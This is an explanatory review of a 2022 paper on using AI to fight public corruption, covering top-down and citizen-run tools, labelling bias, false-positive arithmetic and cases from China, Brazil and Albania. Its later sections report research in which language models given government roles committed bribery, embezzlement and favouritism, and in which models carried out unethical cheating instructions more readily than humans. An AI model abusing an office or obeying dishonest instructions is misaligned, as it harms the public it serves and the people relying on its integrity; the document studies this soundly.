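# Köbis, Starke and Rahwan on using artificial intelligence to fight corruption

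## What the paper argues and how the argument developed

Governments, campaign groups and journalists have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search contracts, expense claims and bank records for signs of corruption. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption*, argue that the effect of these tools depends largely on who runs them. When governments run them, they tend to strengthen people who already hold power, which creates new opportunities for abuse. Similar tools run by citizens, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and journalists can help the public keep officials in check.

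Nature Machine Intelligence published the article in May 2022 as a Perspective, a format in which researchers argue for a view based on existing work. The authors draw on behavioural research, political science, news reports and descriptions of working tools, but they ran no experiment and collected no data. Checking whether the thesis is true therefore requires looking at those tools and what became of them.

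Nils Köbis, who studies corruption and unethical behaviour, and Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, wrote the paper at the Center for Humans and Machines, part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Their co-author, Christopher Starke, is a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam. Rahwan had come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to head the new Center. According to *New Director*, the institute's announcement of the appointment, Rahwan was best known for work on the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. That work raised the question of whether the driver, the manufacturer or society at large should set the values that guide a car's decisions, and much the same question comes up in the work on corruption.

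### Terms and scope

Köbis and colleagues use the usual definition of corruption, the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. Entrusted power is power that someone holds on behalf of others, as a minister or a purchasing manager does. For AI they borrow the wording of a European Commission expert group, which defines an AI system as one that analyses its environment and acts, with some degree of autonomy, to reach specific goals. This autonomy separates AI from what they call static information technology, such as a website on which people report bribes. They shorten "AI-based anti-corruption tool" to AI-ACT, a broad term that covers a neural network that predicts where corruption will occur, a program that flags odd expense claims and a Twitter bot that recruits volunteers.

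Köbis, Starke and Rahwan limit their argument to public corruption, which involves power entrusted within the public sector and ranges from a head of state who embezzles public funds to a traffic officer who asks drivers for bribes. They leave aside private corruption, which takes place entirely inside business, for instance when a manager embezzles or one firm bribes another. They give two reasons: developers have aimed most of the tools at public corruption, and it arguably does society more harm. The first reason is practical and hard to fault. They assert the second without a comparison, though little of the later argument depends on it. Because of this restriction, the thesis concerns a state and its citizens, and would need restating for a company that monitors its own purchasing department.

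### Three reasons for hope

The case for optimism starts with AI's ability to learn. Unlike a conventional database, which holds whatever officials enter, a machine-learning system finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, so it can do detection work that used to need a person. Köbis and colleagues cite researchers who predicted corruption in Spanish provinces from news reports, and others who did so for Italian municipalities from police archives.

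Another attraction of AI is that it can help people search leaks such as the Pandora Papers, which expose kleptocrats who hide money behind networks of shell companies but are too large to sift unaided. The authors describe the contest with kleptocrats as a technological arms race and note that Microsoft had started to offer anti-corruption products to governments.

Impartiality, the last of the three, matters most to the argument and is also the most open to doubt. Officials often have a personal stake in the cases before them, and the authors cite meta-analyses on how people bend moral rules when they are tempted by money or short of time. An algorithm doesn't stand to gain money, and it applies the same rule all day. Where police and prosecutors are themselves corrupt, which the authors call a corruption trap, handing decisions to a machine might bypass them.

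Köbis, Starke and Rahwan write that AI is impartial "in principle". The qualifier matters because a system without interests of its own still serves whoever picks its training data, sets its threshold and decides what to do with its output. They accept this. After the three hopes, they discuss three challenges: poor data, the balance between false accusations and missed cases, and how much to leave to the machine. They turn to the operator only after these.

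### Who runs the tool

The hopes and challenges described so far apply to every AI-ACT. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan argue that the tools differ in how they affect the distribution of power. In top-down use, a government or another institution in authority runs the tool. Their main example is Zero Trust, a Chinese system that cross-referenced 150 protected databases, including officials' bank statements and property transfers, to calculate the probability of corruption. In bottom-up use, citizens, NGOs or journalists use the tool to watch those in authority. For example, the Brazilian bot Rosie tweets suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

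Köbis, Starke and Rahwan argue that whoever holds the data and the code holds power. A government that wants to catch corrupt officials needs sensitive records and the means to combine them, and it can use the same infrastructure to watch its critics. Concentrated power makes abuse more likely, so a campaign against corruption can end up increasing it, especially where the rule of law is weak. Tools that citizens use to monitor the state might instead shift power towards citizens.

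Köbis, Starke and Rahwan write in the abstract that top-down use "can" consolidate power, and in the conclusion that it "tends to". One well-documented case would establish the first claim, but the second is about what usually happens and needs evidence from many governments, including some with independent courts and a free press. They ask for extra caution rather than for governments to leave the tools alone. They also ask for what Rahwan has called society in the loop, meaning that the people a system affects have a say in its goals and trade-offs. They are hopeful but not certain about citizens' tools, and they warn that a program for reporting corruption could turn into a campaign of denunciation.

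### From conference paper to article

The contrast between governments and citizens entered the argument later. *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool* (Köbis and Starke, 2020), presented at a conference of the European Consortium for Political Research in August 2020, classified the technology by its autonomy and by the stage of work it served, from detecting corruption through prosecuting it to preventing it. The least autonomous systems only stored information for human analysts. More autonomous ones reported suspicious patterns to an investigator, and the next level published those patterns before any human had checked them. Fully independent systems did not yet exist. The paper already mentioned surveillance as a danger, but it did not classify systems by who operated them.

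Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021) introduced that division in a February 2021 preprint, *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)*, which compared top-down and bottom-up approaches under three headings: input data, algorithmic design and institutional implementation. The comparison is fairly even, and governments have the advantage on several points. They have better access to data, whereas citizens depend on what officials release or someone leaks. Governments can also use an algorithm that flags cases more readily, since a compliance officer can check each flag in private before anyone is named. The authors advise citizens' groups that publish their flags directly to make their algorithms flag cases less readily.

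On implementation, Köbis, Starke and Rahwan first ask whether to use AI at all, and grant that ordinary software or a simple regression might sometimes be enough. They think autonomous systems are most promising in government, where a machine that officials can't interfere with might replace a corrupt process. They worry that a steady stream of accusations from citizens' tools may numb people, feed cynicism about politics, or even make people feel free to break rules themselves, so they suggest sending out reports in batches.

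In the article, fifteen months after the preprint, the authors judge the same facts differently. They had counted governments' access to data as an advantage, but now treat it as the basis of unprecedented surveillance. Their main worry about surveillance in 2021 was that officials who felt watched would work less, lose trust in their employer or resign, whereas in 2022 they worry that rulers will use the tools to find and remove political opponents. They drop the point that private checking protects the wrongly accused, along with most of the warnings about overloaded and cynical citizens. They now recommend society in the loop for top-down use, having earlier asked for it in all AI-ACT.

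In the preprint, Köbis and colleagues already ask whether sensitive data would be better off with journalists or civil society if the government is notoriously corrupt. They leave the question open there, and the article is in large part their answer. They support that answer with research on how surveillance and concentrated power lead to abuse, but they do not compare how government tools and citizens' tools have performed in either version. The considerations that favoured governments in 2021 still apply, so someone who reads only the article gets a sharper contrast than the earlier analysis would support.

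In the same year, Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022) wrote a companion working paper for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, *The corruption risks of artificial intelligence*. It is about "corrupt AI", which they define as the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain, whether in designing, manipulating or applying them. They recommend regulation, mandatory audits of models, transparent code and data, and ethics training for programmers.

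### What makes a tool top-down

All of this assumes that one can tell a top-down tool from a bottom-up one. Usually one can, because who built the tool, who uses it and whom they watch with it are linked. In the top-down case, a ministry writes software, its auditors use it, and officials or contractors are the targets. In the bottom-up case, volunteers write software, the public reads the results, and politicians are the targets. In the preprint, Köbis and colleagues do not separate developers from users. In the article, they describe tools as "implemented" by one side or the other, which could mean built or used.

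The people who develop an anti-corruption tool may not be the people who use it. Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General, a federal watchdog, built a chatbot named Cida through which members of the public send complaints to government ombudsmen. Cida is top-down if tools are classified by developer but looks bottom-up if they are classified by user, though the complaints still go to the state. Classifying by developer is easier, because software usually has a known origin while its users change, but it fits the argument about power less well. Köbis, Starke and Rahwan fear top-down use because governments hold the data and act on the results, and that would still be true if a government bought its software from a start-up or copied it from an activist's public code. Control of the code also matters, since whoever has it can change what counts as suspicious. Still, if the thesis needs a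 single test, the best one is probably who controls the data and decides what happens after the software flags something.

Companies are a further difficulty. Köbis's later slides, *AI and (Anti-)Corruption*, put "Governments & companies" on the top-down side, but a firm that watches its own staff for embezzlement is dealing with private corruption, which the 2022 article excludes.

In *Who Acts, and Who Is Watched?*, Aizupiete and Jekabsone (2026), of Riga Technical University, applied the distinction to the European Union. They searched the Scopus database and found only three articles that combined AI and corruption with either "top-down" or "bottom-up". They classified tools by all three criteria, and their overview lists five, four of them top-down. Arachne scores the risk of projects and contractors that receive EU funds, Datacros looks for anomalies in company ownership, Digiwhist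 aims to make public procurement more transparent, and Ravn summarises documents. They call the fifth, a research project named Falcon, mixed, because governments and civil society groups can both use it. The one bottom-up tool they found, Red Flags in Hungary, checked procurement documents automatically and published the risky ones, but it has been inactive since 2023.

Some of the labels depend heavily on the criterion. A private company created Ravn, which counts as top-down because public bodies used it. A consortium of six universities created Digiwhist, which seems top-down only if university researchers count as an authority. The terms have also shifted in meaning. Aizupiete and Jekabsone describe top-down use as public institutions monitoring society, whereas Zero Trust targeted the state's own workforce. They use "corruption trap" for the danger of someone manipulating or misusing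 AI, which is close to "corrupt AI" in the Transparency International paper, while Köbis, Starke and Rahwan use it for something AI might help people escape.

The list is weak evidence of how many tools exist. The two researchers compiled it with Google searches and ChatGPT, it includes a British tool, and they acknowledge that much information about government systems is not public. They could trace Saler, a tool from an earlier account, only to an inactive home page. They probably missed government tools, and may well have missed small citizens' projects that publish only in their own language. Even so, the search found only one citizens' tool, already dormant, which suggests that bottom-up use has few working examples in the EU. A shortage of open government data (official records published for anyone to use) can't fully explain this, because nine of the ten countries that Aizupiete and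 Jekabsone name as the OECD's best performers on open data are EU members.

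## How a system flags corruption and where it errs

A detection system narrows a large body of records to a shorter list of cases for someone to examine. Programmers first convert the records into variables, such as an official's years of service or the number of firms that bid for a contract. The system then combines these into a risk score for each case and flags every case that scores above a threshold.

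The simplest way to produce a score is to write rules. In *Using AI to fight corruption in the Brazilian government*, Marzagão (2017) counted warning signs such as shared phone numbers (30,302 bidders), shared addresses (2,882 bidders) and identical bids (532,986) in Brazilian public procurement in 2014 alone. Rules that flag such signs need no past cases to learn from, but they catch only what someone has already thought of, and two firms may share an address for innocent reasons. Machine learning can find combinations that no auditor would have tried, but it depends heavily on people having correctly labelled past cases as corrupt or honest.

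### Where the data and labels come from

In the 2021 preprint, Köbis and colleagues name four sources of data. Government records include tenders, contracts and internal files. Leaks, such as the Panama Papers, reveal information that governments withhold, but sometimes compromise people's privacy. Citizens report bribes on sites such as India's I Paid a Bribe, which had gathered more than 197,000 reports. The last source is text from newspapers and social media.

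All four have weaknesses. Reports on I Paid a Bribe describe the petty bribery that people actually encounter, but nobody can confirm any single report. The site also sensibly stops users from naming the official, to discourage false accusations, so a system can't use the reports to identify corrupt individuals.

A more serious difficulty is the lack of ground truth. People can tell whether an email is spam by reading it, but they cannot tell whether a civil servant takes bribes by reading that person's file, so developers use convictions or news reports as labels. Köbis and colleagues point out in the 2022 article that political agendas can influence who gets investigated and convicted, and that the number of news reports may depend on how free and how good the press is.

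A model that learns from detected cases gets better at finding similar ones, while the cases that investigators overlooked stay hidden. Resimić (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, calls this the selective labelling problem. Ordinary testing won't expose the fault because developers usually test a model on cases with the same kind of label, so a high score means that the model predicts who gets caught.

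The Spanish research that Köbis and colleagues cite forecasts reported corruption, so a province where journalists and judges looked less closely would appear cleaner than it was. In *Predicting Public Corruption with Neural Networks* (2018), López-Iturriaga and Pastor Sanz used cases from 2000 to 2012 that had reached the courts or the press, which the newspaper El Mundo had collected. They fed economic and political data on Spain's provinces into self-organising maps, a type of neural network that places similar cases close together. According to Resimić, the model could forecast corruption in some provinces up to three years ahead, and the factors associated with corruption included taxes on real estate and long rule by one party, which are plausible warning signs.

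Some researchers avoid the problem by predicting something they can observe. Katona and Fazekas (2024), whose work Resimić also summarises, used about 119,000 Hungarian contracts to predict which tenders would attract only one bidder. Adding the tenders' wording to the model raised its accuracy from 77% to 82%. The labels are reliable because the number of bidders is known for every tender, but a single bid is only a sign of possible corruption.

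A better remedy is to choose whom to investigate by lottery, as Brazil's federal auditors did with municipalities. The auditors may still miss things, but political interests don't decide where they look. *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* describes a model that predicts corruption in these municipalities from their budgets. In simulations, audits guided by the model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits. This is probably the strongest evidence here that a learned model can help. But a government that dropped the lottery and audited only the municipalities the model flagged would lose its source of fair labels, and later versions of the model would reproduce the old bias.

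### Scoring Brazil's civil servants

Köbis and colleagues illustrate the problem with labels using MARA, a project of Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General that scored individual civil servants. They describe its training data as past convictions. More precisely, the office used records of thousands of employees punished for administrative misconduct, a wider category than corruption. Marzagão, the source they cite, lists some of the variables: whether a person got the job through an entrance exam or political connections, whether they own a company, what position they hold and whether they have been punished before. Past punishment is therefore both an input and the outcome the model is trained to predict. Resimić reports the criticism that an official in a department with strict internal oversight could get a higher score than an equally corrupt colleague in a lax one.

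The office had still not put MARA into daily use by 2021, so although the bias in its scores was a real risk, MARA is not an example of a tool in use harming people.

A related model from the same office is better documented. *Modelos Preditivos para Avaliação de Risco de Corrupção de Servidores Públicos Federais* (Carvalho, 2015) describes a model meant to help a small team of analysts decide whom to examine among more than a million federal employees. Carvalho took the government's register of expelled staff, kept those expelled for corruption and treated everyone else as honest, although, as the thesis acknowledges, some of the others were surely corrupt too. Carvalho tried to reduce the resulting error by fitting the model thousands of times to different random samples and averaging the results. This reduces the influence of any one mislabelled person, but it can't correct for systematic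 differences between corrupt officials who escape detection and those who get caught.

The final model has 32 variables. The score rises with a past suspension, an earlier investigation, an average stake of more than about 35% in private companies, or party membership. Party membership is an awkward variable for a government to use. In the final test, the model flagged 86% of the expelled officials and did not flag 81% of the others.

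### A satire cited as a working tool

The 2022 article also says that innovative projects have shown AI can detect "risk zones" for corruption. It cites Lavigne, Clifton and Tseng (2017), whose *Predicting Financial Crime* presents a model that predicts white-collar crime block by block across the United States. They trained the model on disciplinary records from FINRA, which regulates financial firms, and on the locations of investment advisers, liquor licences and tax-exempt organisations. They report 90.12% accuracy.

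The project satirised predictive policing, the use of crime data to decide where to send police. The New Inquiry, the magazine that launched it, said that typical policing apps criminalise poverty and that this one "criminalizes wealth". In BuzzFeed News' *This app alerts you to white collar wrongdoing*, Lavigne called it "both a troll and totally sincere" and pointed out that financial crime isn't tied to a location. The model was real and the complaint that police technology ignores the rich was sincere, but nobody was proposing that officers patrol Wall Street and search bankers.

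Lavigne, Clifton and Tseng write in a deadpan tone throughout, which may explain the mistake. They say they averaged the faces of 7,000 corporate executives to produce a typical criminal for each zone, and they promise "real-time facial analysis". In the preprint, Köbis and colleagues quote that promise as one of the first efforts to predict corruption from faces. The example also fits their subject poorly, because FINRA disciplines brokers and financial firms, while the 2022 article is about public officials.

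The error does only limited damage to the article, because the Spanish and Italian studies also support the claim that a model can learn from past cases. But the article loses one of the few projects it offers as proof that the technology works. The satirical map still illustrates the point about labels fairly well, because a system trained on a financial regulator's records will rate any area with financial firms as high-risk.

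### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with perfect labels, a system will sometimes flag an honest person as corrupt (a false positive) or miss a corrupt one (a false negative). Changing the threshold usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the results can be surprising because corruption is fairly rare.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 officials are corrupt, which makes 1,000 corrupt and 99,000 honest. At a loose threshold, the system flags 90% of the corrupt officials and 5% of the honest ones. At a strict threshold, it flags 60% of the corrupt officials and 0.5% of the honest ones.

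| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt officials flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Corrupt officials missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest officials flagged | 4,950 | 495 |
| Share of flagged officials who are corrupt | about 15% | about 55% |

At the loose threshold, more than five out of six flagged officials are innocent, even though the system correctly clears 95% of honest officials. Honest officials so outnumber corrupt ones that even a small error rate produces many false flags. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99% of these officials and still miss every corrupt one.

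The same arithmetic applies to Carvalho's model. In the test, 82% of the officials it flagged had been expelled for corruption, but half the people in the test sample were expelled officials. If 1% of the workforce were corrupt and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of flags would be correct, and the model would flag a fifth of all staff. The true rate of corruption is unknown. Vasconcelos (2021), who studied civil servants in Brazil's Federal District, found one known case for every 707 people. At that rate, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct, although some of the "false" ones would be corrupt officials whom nobody had caught. Analysts can still use the model to set priorities, as Carvalho intended, by starting with the highest scores, but a flag alone would not be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

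### Where to set the threshold

Decision theory gives a simple rule, provided that the scores are calibrated. Calibrated means that of all the officials given a 20% probability of being corrupt, about 20% really are. Let *p* be the probability for one official, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Flagging that official has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Leaving them alone has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

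*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If missing a corrupt official is as bad as flagging an honest one, the threshold for flagging is 50%. It falls to 10% if missing a corrupt official is nine times as bad, and rises to 90% if flagging an honest one is nine times as bad.

A model trained on a sample that is half corrupt, as Carvalho's was, gives scores calibrated for a population that is also half corrupt. If only 1% of the real workforce is corrupt, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 1%. Someone who used 50% as the threshold without correcting for this would be treating one missed case as being as bad as 99 false alarms.

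The rule supports the preprint's advice that governments should flag cases more readily than citizens' groups, as long as Köbis and colleagues are right about the harm from errors. A false flag takes some of a compliance officer's time, but it can ruin someone's reputation if a bot like Rosie tweets it. The harm depends on what happens after the flag, and only indirectly on who runs the system. A citizens' group that checks its flags before publishing can use a lower threshold, and a government that suspends people as soon as the system flags them needs a higher one.

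The advice also assumes that the government has enough people to do the checking, but Brazil's experience with Alice, a bot that looks for problems in public tenders, suggests otherwise. The Office of the Comptroller General created Alice in 2015 and shared the code with the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending. The original version searched documents for set patterns of text, and the court added a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Every day Alice checks the official gazette and the government's procurement portal and emails auditors about suspicious tenders, so they can step in before anyone signs a contract.

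Alice's accuracy was 88.27% in testing and 73.91% in later auditing. According to Resimić, it helped auditors suspend or cancel tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion (about US$1.75 billion) between 2019 and 2022. In the state of Goiás, its alerts led to the suspension of two calls for tenders for a construction project. These results are substantial, but the total is the value of the tenders, not of any corruption in them, and an agency may have to withdraw a tender because of an honest mistake. Auditors also complained that Alice was flooding their inboxes, and the court had too few staff to check every alert.

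A corrupt official who is flagged but never checked is in effect a false negative. In the illustration above, suppose the office has time to check 1,095 cases, the number flagged by the strict threshold. With that threshold, it finds 600 corrupt officials. The loose threshold flags 5,850 cases, and if the office checks 1,095 of them at random, it finds about 168 corrupt officials. The loose threshold, meant to reduce the number of missed cases, then increases it. Auditors can avoid this by checking the highest scores first, but then their capacity sets the threshold. The preprint's claim that governments "can afford to over-report" is therefore true only of governments with enough auditors to check the extra flags.

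### Accuracy, explanation and gaming

Investigators who check a flagged case also need to know why the system flagged it, because they can't do much with a number alone. An accused official has an interest in the explanation too. Köbis and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and ease of explanation. Complex models that draw on large amounts of data are often more accurate, but even their developers may struggle to explain a particular result. Simpler models are easier to explain but may miss more.

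The accuracy lost by making a model explainable varies from case to case. Huber and Imhof (2023), whose study Resimić summarises, used an image-recognition network to identify cartel members from their bidding patterns in Japan and Switzerland, and were right about 95% of the time on average. Their method is hard to interpret, so an investigator would need other evidence to explain the accusation. Carvalho's work seems to have lost little accuracy by using a simpler model. An early version with 120 variables correctly classified 80% of the officials in its validation sample, and the final version, with 32, correctly classified 83% in separate test data.

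Köbis and colleagues point out that a model people can understand is also easier to game. A corrupt official who learns that company ownership raises the score can put the shares in a cousin's name, though a past suspension is much harder to erase. Developers can retrain the model as behaviour changes, or choose variables that are difficult to fake. Keeping the model secret only partly helps, because the officials who run it know what triggers a flag. Resimić warns that they could sell that information to the people the model is meant to catch.

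## Government use, autonomy and the concentration of power

Human review of flagged cases works only if the reviewers are honest, and in a corruption trap they often aren't. Köbis and colleagues give the examples of police officers who halt investigations for bribes and prosecutors general who choose whom to charge for political reasons. Adding a reviewer in such a place may only add another person to bribe. Köbis and colleagues see great potential in a system with no human in the loop because officials could not tamper with its decisions.

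### Taking people out of the loop

Köbis, Starke and Rahwan worry about letting AI make anti-corruption decisions without human review. Such review is one of the checks on power, and without it a false flag can lead to an accusation that nobody has checked. Citizens would have to accept a machine's decision, and research they cite suggests that people often distrust AI to make final decisions in public matters. Officials may lose skills they no longer practise, such as recognising when someone is hinting at a bribe. They may also feel less responsible for reporting a colleague if they think the software is dealing with corruption.

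Keeping a person in charge doesn't remove all of these dangers. Köbis and colleagues warn that people may follow an algorithm's recommendations blindly, so that the software effectively decides even though an official signs off on the decision. They describe the tension between human control and autonomy but do not resolve it.

The argument for autonomy also leaves out the people who can influence a system without handling individual decisions. If a system awards road contracts by itself, officials still choose which records it reads. If they leave out the register of company owners, it can't detect that the minister's brother owns the winning firm. Programmers write the scoring rule and could give so much weight to "experience" that only one bidder ever wins. Someone else pays for the servers and can switch them off. Bribing any of these people could be worth far more than bribing a reviewer,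 because a single change affects every later contract.

Autonomous AI could still help where corruption is mostly local. If hundreds of clerks take small bribes and the ministry that runs the software is honest, automating the clerks' decisions removes many opportunities for bribery at once. But automation gives a corrupt ministry more control over the outcome.

### From data to power

The first objection to government use is that governments combine private records to find corrupt officials. Köbis and colleagues write that most top-down tools depend on such records, but their only example is China's Zero Trust. The claim is fairly convincing for systems that score people but much weaker for those that score tenders, such as Brazil's Alice, which uses procurement records instead.

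A government could clearly also use the combined records to watch its critics. How often governments do this is an empirical question, on which Köbis and colleagues mostly cite general works on AI and surveillance.

Köbis and colleagues cite more research for their next claim, that concentrated power leads to abuse. Some of it is psychological research on how people behave once they hold power, such as a study by Bendahan and colleagues that linked leaders' corruption to their power and testosterone. Applying these findings to states is partly an analogy, because a government consists of many people, and courts, rival ministries and elections may restrain it. Köbis and colleagues also cite a paper by Laskowski and colleagues, which they describe as econometric evidence. Its subject, surveillance and the incentive to abuse power, is much closer to their claim.

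Finally, Köbis and colleagues argue that where the rule of law is weak, incumbents will aim AI anti-corruption tools (AI-ACT) at their opponents. They quote a Transparency International blog post, according to which anti-corruption campaigns "are primarily used by incumbents to target political opponents" and algorithms may make this more efficient. Such abuse of campaigns is familiar, but the claim about algorithms is a prediction. The article stresses this danger most but offers the least direct evidence for it, and names no government that has used an AI-ACT to remove its opponents.

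### China's Zero Trust and later systems

Zero Trust is the article's main example of a government tool in use. In *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (South China Morning Post), Chen (2019) reported that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities, and that government officials were resisting it. Köbis and colleagues cite this report but leave out the resistance and the small number of places. They introduce Zero Trust as a project to stamp out corruption in a workforce of more than 60 million, which makes a limited experiment sound like a national system.

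The figure of 8,721 is weak evidence of the system's accuracy without the number of innocent people the system flagged. Investigators might also have caught some of the guilty without the system.

Combining officials' private records gave whoever ran Zero Trust more control over those officials, but their resistance limited the system's reach in practice. That limit isn't very reassuring, because it came from the people under scrutiny and gave ordinary citizens no more say than before. The resistance also suggests that a corruption trap can defeat the technology meant to break it, since corrupt officials have a strong incentive to obstruct a system that works.

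Chinese authorities have continued to adopt such tools. Kam (2025) of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how discipline inspectors in the city of Suihua used the language model DeepSeek to search records of old-age subsidies. They found that three dead people were still receiving payments, which led them to uncover collusion among officials. Kam expects AI to speed up investigations but warns that it could centralise power, because the Communist Party defines the political norms that the tools must follow.

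In early 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission and seven other Chinese agencies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, AI tools should flag irregularities in tender documents, supervise the committees that review bids and look for signs of bid-rigging. The authorities are to use the findings as a "reference", so people still decide what to do.

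The same report describes a case from Zhejiang province, where an anti-corruption agency detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, in January 2025 after AI flagged possible misconduct in the tendering for several public projects. Feng had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of review committees, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Wang Rongfei, who works for the agency, said that staff could not look at every project and that the data gave them leads.

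The state broadcaster CCTV publicised the case in a documentary series. The authorities chose to show this success, and such a series would be unlikely to include false alarms. The case is still a plausible example of software finding a lead that an overstretched office would have missed.

The bidding tools probably need less private data than Zero Trust did. But national agencies have written the guidelines, and if local governments follow them, the central government will be able to see local decisions across the country. That could be good for people whose local officials take bribes, but it gives them no new way to check the central government.

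### Human review and official secrecy in Brazil

A survey in Brazil covered 31 tools that used some form of AI against corruption and were operating in 2020. Government agencies had built 23 of them and civil society groups seven, while the Federal Police had outsourced one to IBM. The survey drew on public catalogues, requests under Brazil's access-to-information law and 13 interviews between June 2020 and March 2021. The interviewees were seven citizens with technical skills, four government developers and two experts.

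None of the 31 tools in the sample made decisions without human supervision, so none had the full autonomy that was being debated. Fernando Sola created FARO, which assesses complaints from the public, and had hoped to bring it closer to full autonomy. Sola expected it to decide which complaints deserved investigation so that staff could do other work, but said in 2021 that it graded some well while others still needed a person.

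The federal tax authority uses Sisam to find errors in import declarations. Inspectors distrusted it at first but came to rely on it as more of its predictions proved correct. Relying on a tool with a good record is sensible, but it could also begin the loss of skill that Köbis and colleagues fear.

ContÁgil, another of the tax authority's tools, is a counterexample to the power argument. It maps links between people and companies, and can do in an hour what would take an inspector a week. In Operation Car Wash, a vast corruption investigation that became public in 2014, it helped to connect shell companies with politicians, senior civil servants and business leaders. This doesn't show whether the investigators chose their targets fairly, but a government tool did help to expose powerful people. Brazil has several agencies with overlapping duties that oversee one another, which probably made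 this easier.

Outsiders have more trouble overseeing the agencies' software. When the survey's author asked about AI tools, the Federal Police first replied that they had no contract for using AI against corruption. After an appeal that included links to public videos and reports about three of their tools, they gave incomplete answers, saying that more detail could compromise investigations. The audit court of Rio de Janeiro state would not give even general information about Iris, which uses street-level photographs and other data to estimate whether a bidder is a ghost company. Other agencies answered every question, so the secrecy seems to depend partly on each agency's habits.

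The risk of gaming gives agencies a legitimate reason for some secrecy, but they can still let an outside auditor inspect a tool under a confidentiality agreement. Brazilian law allows official control bodies to audit these systems, while civil society is in practice shut out. The survey's author criticises the 2021 preprint for discussing bias, transparency and auditing so little. Köbis and Starke did recommend mandatory audits in their later paper for Transparency International, but the developers in Brazil had hardly begun to think about the problem. When asked about concerns over bias, one developer who had helped create at least two tools paused for a long time and said no.

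### Testing the claim of impartiality

The hope that AI can help break a corruption trap depends on the claim that algorithms pursue no interests of their own. That claim reasonably describes a program that scores tenders, but it is less obviously true of a language model that plans, negotiates and pursues a goal.

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had six language models play government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three invented systems of government. These were labelled communist, socialist and federal, and each had 21 to 28 institutions. Another model searched 28,112 transcript segments for abuses of office. For three of the six models, the table gives the share of simulations with at least one clear case of what the researchers call core corruption, such as bribery, embezzlement or favouritism.

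| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that were corrupt almost everywhere. The evidence for this is thin. Each percentage comes from only 8 to 12 simulations, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude under the federal system runs from 26% to 88%. The federal system also had the most institutions, which gave the models more chances to produce at least one offence. As they warn, the labels are no guide to real governments. Newer models may also behave differently.

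When the researchers gave the models offices and objectives, some abused those offices. This undermines the idea that AI must be honest because it can't spend a bribe, but it can't show how often an AI system in a real ministry would be corrupt.

An AI system with no interests of its own can still serve those of the person using it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating earned more money. According to the preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people asked for more cheating when they didn't have to spell it out, but could instead choose the examples a machine learned from or give it a broad goal and leave the method to the machine. This happened whether they chose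 to delegate or had to.

In procurement, for example, an official who would never write a rule favouring a friend's company might be willing to train the system on contracts that the friend had won.

The researchers also compared language models with human agents who received instructions in ordinary language. The models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Although experimental participants are not ministers, the result is directly relevant to the hope that AI will bypass corrupt officials. A corrupt minister normally needs subordinates, some of whom refuse or talk to a journalist, and obedient software would remove that obstacle.

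### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than most governments in presenting AI as an incorruptible official. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant, would become a minister. According to the law firm Akin Gump's note *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid for a public contract independently, and Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". The avatar's speech to parliament included the claim that it had "no personal ambitions or interests" (Charter97, 2026). Köbis and colleagues made almost exactly the same argument for AI's impartiality in principle.

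Diella began as a chatbot on the government's online portal. AKSHI, the agency responsible for it, also manages state databases and IT systems. In December 2025 a special court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials during an investigation into suspected irregularities in public tenders. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They had not indicted anyone, and the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

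There is no evidence that anyone corrupted Diella. But a program that isn't itself corrupt would be little protection if the people in charge of its data and code were dishonest.

It is also unclear how much Diella has done. Charter97 reports that experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella in December 2025 with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But two months later, Shehu (2026) wrote in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot, and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it could make decisions autonomously. In August the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, which makes it hard to credit Diella with any improvement.

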